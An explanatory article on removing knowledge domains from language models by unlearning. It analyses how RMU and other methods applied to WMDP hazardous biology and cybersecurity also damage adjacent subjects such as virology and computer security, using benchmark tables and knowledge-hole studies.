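# Collateral capability loss when a knowledge domain is removed from a language model

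## What it means to remove a knowledge domain from a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. By training on a very large body of writing, it acquires facts and skills that its developers did not individually choose, such as French verb endings, how a virus enters a cell, and how to scan a network for open ports. Developers may later want to remove some of this knowledge. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen body of knowledge. This tends to remove harmless knowledge too. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that using its method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), to remove hazardous biology from several models also removed much of their introductory virology.

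Developers try to remove a knowledge domain for two reasons, to prevent misuse and to protect confidential information. The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get round the refusal. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge could reveal little even if a jailbreak succeeded. Confidentiality matters because an AI laboratory has unpublished methods that many of the models it runs do not need to know. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction between removing the influence of particular data, which matters most for intellectual property, and removing a capability, which matters more for safety. One of its examples of protected material is the Harry Potter books, which are very different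 from trade secrets in machine learning, though the technical task looks similar.

To protect confidentiality, a laboratory may want a model that does competent machine-learning research but lacks one secret technique. This case most clearly raises the question of whether anyone can remove the technique without losing the general research skill.

### How a model holds what it knows

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. For each of the model's weights (the billions of adjustable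 numbers that make up the network), the gradient gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a much smaller set of texts, starting from weights that are already trained. Most methods that remove knowledge from a finished model are a kind of fine-tuning.

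Training on a sentence about Ebola adjusts a great many weights at once, and sentences about cookery and contract law adjust the same weights, so training does not create a separate entry for each fact. Storage is also limited. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts across all subjects.

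The model's weights are arranged in a sequence of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer receives one vector (a long list of numbers) per token. To this vector it adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. The sum goes to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the vector of activations that encodes a piece of text at a given layer is that layer's representation of the text.

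In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the representation of the name through only a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still produced "German", the skipped layers were not necessary. In both models they tested, each with about 8 billion weights, most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. Most facts could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set of layers, which was deeper and longer. A method that disables only the layers a model normally uses to retrieve a fact might therefore leave it able to retrieve that fact through others.

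Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts through the training of a 7-billion-weight model, asking for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model could retrieve a fact in one format but not in another it had already mastered, which would not be expected if all formats drew on a single store. They then searched several models for small groups of components that served one fact in one format. In one representative set of results, on the official languages of countries, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most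 8%. The study used facts about subjects such as capitals and musical instruments, and virology may well behave differently. Still, Elhelo and colleagues reasonably warn that unlearning that targets one question format may leave the knowledge intact for the others.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the ones in its pretraining text, and *knows* the fact if it answers questions about it correctly across many phrasings. A wrong answer after unlearning is evidence that the model no longer knows the fact, but much weaker evidence that its weights no longer encode it.

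### What should go and what should stay

A developer might want a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon but can still help a doctor. This means removing methods for making a pathogen spread more easily while keeping knowledge of how antiviral drugs work and how a clinician tells influenza from a cold.

The forget set is the collection of texts that represents the knowledge to be removed. For biology, Li and colleagues used papers on hazardous topics from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The retain set is the collection of texts that the removal method uses to protect the knowledge to be kept. The same group built one from general biology papers, excluding any that matched their hazardous keywords, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia text. Adjacent knowledge is harmless knowledge close in subject to the forget set, which in the example is medical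 virology. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly splits the retain set into a "neighbor set", which resembles the forget set without containing the target, and everything else.

Liu and colleagues write the usual objective as a sum that fine-tuning then tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is small when the model answers prompts from the forget set the way the developer now wants, for instance with "I don't know". Some methods set no target response and only push the model away from its old one. The retain loss is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, and the developer picks λ to balance the two losses. If λ = 0, the retain loss drops out and nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model.

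The forget set and the retain set are both samples. The forget set need not come from the model's own training data, as Liu and colleagues note, because the target is normally a concept and the removal has to extend to texts the developer never collected. The retain set is meant to represent everything worth keeping, but a skill that none of its texts exercises has no direct protection.

### WMDP and MMLU

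Much of the evidence on removal comes from two multiple-choice tests. One of them, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Guessing yields 25%, so a removal method succeeds on this test when the model's score falls to about 25%.

A public test of how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. The questions cover topics such as expert virology and techniques for reconstructing viruses from genetic sequences. These topics lie between general biology that a model should keep, such as the function of mitochondria, and directly hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for making smallpox, which no question covers. At least two experts checked each question, and the team withheld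 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker would need from it, but a high score does not show that a model could combine the separate pieces of knowledge.

The middle zone also complicates the running example. Nearly a fifth of the benchmark's biology questions (228) concern viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but they judged that wide public access to it had little benefit and could do harm. A hospital might disagree, so what counts as damage depends on where someone set the boundary between knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep.

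MMLU measures the general knowledge that remains after a removal. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, largely from practice exams and similar material that was free online. Chance is again 25%. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%. The subjects include virology and computer security, so a small part of MMLU tests adjacent knowledge. The overall average can hide a loss in these subjects, because if one subject drops from 52% to 25%, a plain average over all 57 falls by less than half a point.

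Both tests are also multiple-choice, and the results of Elhelo and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such scores reflect the knowledge a user can draw out in other ways.

### Three kinds of loss

In a hypothetical example, the original model correctly answers 65% of questions on bioweapons virology and 80% on medical virology. A second model, trained without the forget set, scores 30% and 76%. The unlearned model scores 27% and 58%.

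The fall on bioweapons virology, from 65% to 27%, is the *intended loss*. It is the purpose of the exercise.

The four-point difference between 80% and 76% on medical virology is an *unavoidable loss*, because it comes from the absence of the texts and not from the removal method. For example, a paper on making influenza more transmissible also contains information about how influenza binds to cells. A model that was not trained on the paper lacks that information unless some other text supplies it.

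The other 18 points, from 76% down to 58%, are *collateral loss*, which is knowledge that the method destroyed even though it was meant to be kept and the remaining texts were enough to teach it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) makes this distinction by reserving the term "collateral forgetting" for damage that retraining would have avoided. Its experiments are on image classifiers, but the same definition applies to language models.

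A better algorithm can, at least in principle, reduce collateral loss, but developers can reduce unavoidable loss only by changing the texts, either by narrowing the forget set or by adding new harmless material that teaches what would otherwise be lost.

### The retraining reference and its cost

The second model in the example is the retraining reference, a model trained from the start without the forget data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact and approximate unlearning relative to this reference. Exact unlearning repeats the original training procedure on everything except the forget set. Approximate unlearning is an attempt to bring the finished model close to the reference without repeating the training.

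A reference model trained only on the texts that remain after the domain is removed is a better standard for what should survive than the original model. It has had the chance to learn whatever those texts teach, so nobody has to decide whether receptor binding belongs to medicine or to weapons work. Comparing an unlearned model with the original would count unavoidable losses against the unlearning method.

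A model that was never trained on the domain is a less reliable standard for what should disappear. If the parts of a dangerous procedure are scattered across harmless textbooks, a model that never read the procedure may still be able to piece some of it together, so a developer worried about misuse could reasonably want a score below that model's. The same problem arises with a secret technique when published papers come close to it.

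The practical objection to retraining is its cost, since a developer would have to repeat the most expensive stage of building the model for each body of knowledge to be removed. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) and *ReLearn* (2025) likewise describe it as the ideal but use approximations instead. Liu and colleagues add two problems that money alone may not solve. Retraining requires access to the entire training set, which outside researchers seldom have for a leading model, and somebody must find every document in it that taught the unwanted knowledge, which is sometimes infeasible.

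Researchers can retrain a reference model without the removed knowledge when models are small, like Dolgova and Stich's image classifiers, or when the knowledge is artificial. In the TOFU benchmark, for instance, the facts to be forgotten are biographies of fictional authors. No pretraining text mentions them, so the model learns them in a short round of fine-tuning, and repeating that round without some of the authors takes little compute. Models learn bioweapons virology during pretraining, so a reference model would require repeating pretraining. For large models, researchers therefore usually compare scores after removal with the model's own scores before it, as Li and colleagues do. A drop in those scores includes both unavoidable and collateral loss, so it is an upper limit on the collateral loss as long as retraining would not itself have raised the score.

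## How representation misdirection works and what it damages

RMU, which Li and colleagues released with the WMDP benchmark, is still a common baseline for newer methods. It fine-tunes the model with two losses, both computed from the activations at one layer inside the network rather than from the model's word predictions. One loss pushes the activations of forget texts to values that the later layers cannot use, and the other keeps the activations of retain texts where they were.

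### The forget loss and the retain loss

RMU uses two copies of the model. It changes the weights of one copy and keeps the other frozen to provide the original activations. Before training, it also creates a vector u with as many entries as the model's activation vectors. It picks each entry at random between 0 and 1, rescales the vector to length 1, and then keeps it fixed. Because no entry is negative, any two vectors made this way point in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

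The developer chooses a layer, ℓ. For each token t in a forget text, the updated copy produces an activation vector M_updated(t) at that layer. The forget loss is the squared distance between this vector and a target, c·u, where the number c sets the target's length:

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

The loss approaches zero when every token of every forget text produces the same vector at layer ℓ. The later layers receive information about a text only through these vectors, so they could not then distinguish a passage on influenza from one on anthrax.

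The retain loss compares the two copies of the model on texts from the retain set:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The total loss is the forget loss plus the retain loss weighted by α, the same form as the general objective that Liu and colleagues describe.

If the activation vectors had only two entries, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, the target would be (3.9, 5.2). A forget token with activations (1, −2) would add 2.9² + 7.2², or about 60, to the loss. A retain token whose activations had drifted from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.6, 1.0) would add only 0.01 before weighting, but α = 1200 raises this to 12. A large α heavily penalizes even a slight drift in activations on the retain texts, while activations on the forget texts can move a long way.

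Li and colleagues found it sufficient to compute the loss at layer ℓ alone and to update only three layers, ℓ and the two before it. They changed only the feed-forward weights in those layers. They set ℓ to 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and to 15 for Yi-34B, all open chat models, with roughly 7, 47 and 34 billion weights respectively. The length c was 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two, and α was 1200 for Zephyr, 350 for Yi and 1600 for Mixtral. Training took at most 500 steps. To remove biology and cybersecurity together, they alternated between the two, one update at a time.

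The layers above ℓ keep their old weights, but on forget texts they now receive vectors unlike anything they processed in pretraining. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) worked out that if the activations equal c·u plus a small random error, the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens become partly random too, and the model's confidence in all of them should fall. They had Zephyr answer WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and recorded the highest score at each token it generated. After RMU these scores were generally lower, as the analysis predicts. The resulting text is often nonsense. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) prints sample answers from Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B after RMU and describes them as incoherent on a WMDP prompt and fluent on an unrelated MMLU question.

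RMU trains on the forget texts, not on the WMDP questions. The forget texts are biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The effect still carried over to the questions, including 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr's accuracy on those was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after the removal. A method for removing a whole domain has to generalise in this way, but the same generalisation can also damage the model's knowledge of harmless subjects.

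### CUT and Adaptive RMU

RMU replaced CUT, the method Li and colleagues had used in the first release of their paper. CUT pushed the activations of hazardous texts in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. When the group later tested which parts of the method mattered, they found that the direction contributed nothing. The scores fell because CUT made the activation vectors longer. A random vector of the same length worked equally well, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one.

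This makes RMU less precise than CUT's design suggested. Moving a model towards a novice's state of knowledge would have required specifying what it should still understand, whereas RMU specifies only that later layers should be unable to process the forget texts. Its formula doesn't separate bioweapons virology from medical virology, so the boundary depends on how changes to three layers generalise from some hazardous papers and some Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues similarly note that, with Wikipedia text as the retain set, RMU cannot determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep.

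On Yi-34B, the activation vectors for forget texts lengthened sharply after about 200 training steps. The vectors for harmless biology and computing texts, which the training had not used, stayed about as long as in the frozen model. This is weak evidence that the knowledge behind those texts survived, because a vector can change direction without changing length.

Dang and colleagues fixed c at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr at each layer from the third to the last. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed at layers 11 to 31. At the early layers, the activations of forget texts had norms below 6.5, and training increased them until the activations approached the target. At the later layers, the norms were already above 6.5 and barely changed, so the forget loss did not converge.

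Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed length c with a multiple of the length the vector had in the original model:

adaptive forget loss = average over forget texts x of ‖M_updated(x) − β·‖M_frozen(x)‖·u‖²

In the main experiments β was 5, so the target was five times as long as the original activations at every layer. This scaling makes unlearning work at most layers, and the developer doesn't have to search for a new c at each one.

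Adaptive RMU does not obviously make the removal more precise. At layer 7 of Zephyr, it lowered WMDP-Bio to 23.7%, against 28.8% for ordinary RMU, and WMDP-Cyber to 26.5%, against 28.8%. MMLU also fell further, to 55.0% against 56.8%. Dang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in ordinary RMU, where raising c to lengthen the target removed more hazardous knowledge but also more general knowledge. Adaptive RMU may simply be a stronger form of RMU that is easier to apply.

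### What the 2024 experiments found

Li and colleagues published scores for four MMLU subjects alongside the overall average. College biology and college computer science are broad subjects in the same fields as the hazardous material, while virology and computer security are much closer to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after removal. The group tried LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, which are older unlearning methods, only on Zephyr.

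| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 40.3 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 51.2 |
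| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 67.1 |

On Yi-34B, RMU lowered the average MMLU score only from 72.6% to 70.6%. But the virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing, and the computer security score fell from 84.0% to 46.0%.

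Raw percentages understate such losses, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

For computer security on Yi-34B this is (84 − 46) / (84 − 25) = 38/59, or 64%. The same calculation for every RMU result gives:

| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
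|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (intended) | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| WMDP-Cyber (intended) | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Virology | 97% | 108% | 63% |
| Computer security | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| College biology | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| College computer science | 4% | 16% | gain of 8% |
| All MMLU | 3% | 4% | 3% |

On two of the three models, RMU removed a larger share of the ordinary virology that MMLU tests than of the hazardous biology it was aimed at. The figure of 108% means that Yi finished slightly below chance. The loss in computer security was smaller, between 40% and 64%. These figures are upper limits on collateral loss, because a model retrained without the hazardous material might also have lacked some virology. But a model trained on everything else about virology seems very unlikely to score no better than chance.

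The damage followed subject matter and did not extend to everything related to weapons. Li and colleagues chose not to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities. Scores on the chemistry part of WMDP stayed at 45.8% on Zephyr, fell slightly on Mixtral, from 55.2% to 54.7%, and fell by about 3 points on Yi.

RMU seems to suppress many cybersecurity answers that its forget texts never supplied. *SHRED* (2026) searched those texts for words of at least seven letters from each correct WMDP answer. At least one word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many matches were coincidental. The length cutoff will have hidden some real overlap in cybersecurity, which is full of abbreviations and code. Despite the limited overlap, RMU pushed WMDP-Cyber scores to within 6 points of chance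 on all three models, as one would expect if it disables a broad region of subject matter that also contains ordinary computer security.

### How the older methods compare

Of the three older methods, LLMU trains the model away from its usual predictions on forget texts and towards random ones. SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher, moving the new model's predictions away from the teacher's on forget texts and keeping them close on retain texts. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. SCRUB and SSD began as methods for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them.

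LLMU, SCRUB and SSD all failed to bring WMDP-Bio accuracy near chance, and all lowered the MMLU average more than RMU did. LLMU lowered MMLU by 13.4 points and WMDP-Bio by only 4.2. LLMU and SCRUB also badly damaged the model's ability to converse. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's conversational replies, Zephyr scored 7.33 originally, 7.10 after RMU, 5.48 after SSD, 1.43 after SCRUB and 1.00 after LLMU.

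RMU's advantage is much less clear in subjects close to the target. It lowered Zephyr's virology score by 26.5 points and its WMDP-Bio score by 32.5, or about 0.8 points of virology lost for each point of forgetting. SCRUB lowered the same scores by 12.1 and 19.9, a ratio of about 0.6. The comparison is not quite fair to RMU, because SCRUB left WMDP-Bio accuracy well above chance and the last few points of forgetting may do the most damage. Still, it suggests that RMU's advantage lies mainly in protecting distant subjects, which make up most of the MMLU average.

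### Why the average hardly moves

MMLU's test set contains about 14,000 of its 15,908 questions. Of these, 166 are on virology and 100 are on computer security. If every question counts equally, the two subjects together make up 1.9% of the score.

On Yi-34B, a virology score of 57.2% means 95 correct answers out of 166, and 22.3% means 37. RMU therefore cost 58 correct answers in virology. In computer security, correct answers fell from 84 to 46, a loss of 38. The effect on the average is:

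(58 + 38) / 14,000 = 0.007, or about 0.7 percentage points

So a method that did this much damage to virology and computer security, and none to anything else, would lower Yi's average from 72.6% to 71.9%. Even if the model had got every question in both subjects wrong, the average would have fallen by only 1.3 points. Both subjects have fewer questions than most, so giving each of the 57 subjects equal weight would make the fall in the first example larger, but only from 0.7 points to 1.3.

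Yi's average fell by 2 points, a loss of roughly 280 correct answers. Virology and computer security account for 96 of these, and college biology and college computer science account for another 13. The remaining 170 or so were spread over the other 53 subjects, where each loss was probably too small to notice. Testing only a few subjects can therefore miss mild damage in the others.

Subject scores also have sampling error. A model that can answer half of all computer security questions correctly could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60% on a particular set of 100, because the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. For the 166 virology questions, it is about 4 points. The falls of 20 to 38 points in computer security are far too large to be noise. The changes of −1, −6 and +3 points in college computer science, which also has 100 questions, could be noise. So could the 5-point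 falls in college biology on Zephyr and Yi, given that the subject has 144 questions, although the score fell on all three models.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a manual check of MMLU's questions, found that incorrect answer labels were particularly common in virology. This may partly explain why even GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on virology in Li and colleagues' tests, against 93.9% on college biology. Wrong labels lower the score a knowledgeable model can reach, but the labels were the same before and after the removal, so they cannot easily explain why Yi lost 35 points.

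### Removing law, physics and economics

Biology and cybersecurity might be unusual, because in both fields dangerous and useful knowledge are so closely related. Li and colleagues also tried RMU on three ordinary subjects, again with Zephyr-7B. They built the forget sets from openly licensed textbooks, ranging from secondary-school to graduate level. They split the text into paragraphs and removed most equations. For each subject, they picked one or two closely related MMLU subjects that the model was supposed to still know. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses the same three subjects as an auxiliary test.

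| Removed subject | Score on removed subject | Related subject to keep | Score on related subject | All MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics (secondary-school and college) | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

Removing law cut the model's above-chance accuracy on jurisprudence by 74%. Jurisprudence is the theory of law, so a textbook on international or professional law is bound to contain some of it. Much of this loss was arguably unavoidable, but there is no way to tell how much without a retrained model.

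When RMU removed economics, the model lost only 4.4 points in econometrics (the use of statistics on economic data), the related subject that the researchers had chosen to monitor. That is five of the subject's 114 questions, well within sampling error. Most of the collateral damage was in other subjects. The MMLU average dropped by 3.6 points, and the two targeted economics subjects account for only about 1.5 of those, since they have about 630 questions between them and fell by 33 points. The other 2 points, or nearly 300 answers, came from subjects outside the target, with only five of those answers from econometrics.

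Law shows the opposite pattern. MMLU has over 1,600 law questions, so the intended loss accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4.1-point drop in the average. The worst collateral damage on the test was in jurisprudence, a closely related subject.

The physics result looks mild. In mathematics, Zephyr's score fell 5.4 points from 34.6%. Li and colleagues describe this change as small, but the starting score was less than 10 points above chance, and the fall removed over half of that margin. The loss may be partly noise, because the two mathematics subjects have 370 questions, for which the standard error of such a difference is about 3.4 points. A weak starting score makes damage of any size hard to show, which is a reason to be cautious about tests on small models generally.

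### Subject scores on newer models

Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral date from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced them. A stronger model may separate medical virology from weapons work more cleanly, but few later papers report the scores by subject needed to check whether it does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, still tested WMDP removal on Zephyr-7B and reported only the MMLU average, which fell from 58% to 55% after RMU. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also uses Zephyr, along with the newer Llama-3-8B, but it separates questions near the boundary of the removed domain from other questions.

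The most useful newer evidence comes from Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, who removed hazardous biology from five models and treated MMLU's virology questions as the adjacent subject. Their paper proposes a different safeguard and uses RMU as a comparison. For general knowledge they combined MMLU's biology, virology and non-science subjects into one weighted score. These are their averages over three runs of RMU:

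| Model | WMDP-Bio | Combined MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 → 28.0 | 63.9 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 → 33.5 | 75.8 → 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 → 22.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8 → 37.0 | 71.9 → 51.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 52.0 |

The combined score is not the full MMLU average, so the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Still, losses of 7 to 21 points are much larger than the 1 or 2 points reported in 2024, and virology is too small a part of the combined score to explain them. RMU was attractive because it did little damage to distant subjects, but that may not be true for every model. Results on Llama and Phi also varied a lot between runs, so the size of the loss is hard to predict.

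Lee and colleagues did not tabulate virology scores for these multiple-choice tests, but the loss can be estimated from a combined measure they report, the harmonic mean of the share of hazardous accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept. For Qwen2.5-14B, the combined measure is 0.688 and the share of hazardous accuracy removed is 1 − 22.9/79.2, or 0.71, so the share of virology accuracy kept must be about 0.67. That share is based on raw accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. If the model had started at 54%, for instance, it would have ended at 36% and lost about 60% of its above-chance accuracy, much like Mixtral in 2024.

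The same group also asked the questions without answer options, so guessing helped little, and used another language model to grade the replies. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU reduced correct answers on hazardous biology from 42.7% to 8.4%, a relative drop of 80%, and on virology from 34.3% to 24.7%, a relative drop of 28%. This is a much better separation between the two subjects than any of the 2024 models achieved.

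This evidence is limited because it comes from a single run, graded by a language model. Lee and colleagues also tried several settings for each method and kept the one with the best combined measure, which is higher when the model retains virology knowledge. Part of the improvement over 2024 may therefore come from choosing settings that spared virology, the subject they then tested. A developer could do the same for any neighbouring subject it thought to test, but not for those it overlooked.

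In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) went beyond multiple-choice scores and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. After RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was unchanged on Wikipedia text but rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts and about 100-fold on harmless texts from the same fields. A 100-fold rise means that the probability the model gave to the correct next token typically fell to about a hundredth of what it had been.

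This result is much worse for harmless biology and computing than one would expect from the 2024 college-level scores. The researchers used a different model and applied RMU differently, but the test is also harder to pass. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it scores the correct option above three others, which it can do even after its predictions have become very poor.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to each weight on different kinds of text. With RMU, this sensitivity shifted by 7.05% on the hazardous texts, 6.04% on harmless texts from the same fields and 0.24% on Wikipedia. With Adaptive RMU, the shifts were 6.43%, 6.62% and 0.50%. They therefore class RMU as partially localized and Adaptive RMU as affecting related harmless texts at least as much as its target. However, the margins of error on the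 harmless texts are more than 1 percentage point, so the measurements do not clearly distinguish the two methods or show that either changed its target more than the related harmless texts.

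## Damage that standard benchmarks miss

Scores by subject showed losses in virology that the MMLU average hid, but they also come from multiple-choice questions written in advance. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead searched for harmless questions that a model could answer in its own words before unlearning but not afterwards.

A knowledge hole is a valid, well-formed question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. The question must also be impossible to answer from the information in the forget set, so that the failure is not part of the intended loss.

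The last condition makes knowledge holes a narrower category than collateral loss. If a hazardous paper and an ordinary textbook both explain how influenza binds to cells, losing that explanation is collateral loss but not a knowledge hole, because the forget set also contains that explanation.

### Two ways to find knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues built one set of test questions, the adjacent prompts, from words in the forget set. For RMU, they took 200 passages from the biology papers it uses as forget texts and had a language model write five harmless questions about terms in each passage, preferably terms on the boundary between general biology and expert virology. For three other unlearning methods, the forget set was 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, with four questions for each. For instance, a passage on pipe bombs led to a question about using potassium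 nitrate in agriculture.

They found a second set by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. A question-writing model, Llama-2-7B, started from a harmless seed question and produced a new one. The unlearned model answered it, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the question and the answer together:

- reward = 0 if the question was not valid
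- reward = 10 if the question was valid and the answer was gibberish
- reward = 0 to 9 for any other answer to a valid question, with more for worse answers

Extra terms in the reward favoured questions that differed in wording and meaning from earlier ones, so that the question-writer would not keep repeating one successful question. The researchers kept only the questions that earned the full 10 points.

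GPT-4o mini then filtered both sets, discarding questions that were malformed or that a forget passage could help to answer. For RMU, this cut the adjacent prompts from 1,000 to 105 and the searched prompts from 1,627 to 359. Removing near-duplicates then reduced the searched prompts to 75. Ko and colleagues say the filter removed so many questions because the forget papers contain a lot of ordinary biology. It removed far fewer for the other three methods, cutting their adjacent prompts from 200 to 161.

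The filter for RMU may still have missed some intended losses. The team used Li and colleagues' released RMU model, which was trained on the full collection of forget papers. If the filter compared questions only with the 200 sampled passages, the answers to some of the remaining questions could be elsewhere in that collection.

### What the unlearned models could not answer

The RMU model was a version of Zephyr-7B. The other three methods, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, another open model with about 7 billion weights. All three rely on gradient ascent or something close to it, changing the weights so that the forget texts become less probable. LLMU is one of the older methods in the 2024 comparison. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty (the KL divergence) that grows as the model's predictions on retain texts drift from the original ones. NPOGD treats the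 forget texts as answers to avoid and also trains the model normally on the retain set.

GPT-4o mini graded every answer from 1 to 10. An answer that scored 1 was typically incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Adjacent prompts, mean score | Adjacent prompts scoring 1 | Searched prompts, mean score | Searched prompts scoring 1 | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% of 105 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% of 75 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5% → 57.4% |
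| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% of 161 | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% of 350 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% of 161 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% of 350 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% of 161 | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% of 300 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5% → 53.6% |

Before unlearning, none of the adjacent prompts and at most 1% of the searched prompts scored 1. The RMU row uses a different base model and forget set from the other rows, so the table can't be used to rank RMU against the other methods.

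Results on the adjacent prompts differ most from the standard benchmarks for RMU and NPOGD. After NPOGD, MMLU was slightly higher than before, but responses to almost a third of the adjacent prompts received the lowest possible score. The benchmarks did show some damage from LLMU and GAKL, with MT-Bench falling by more than a point.

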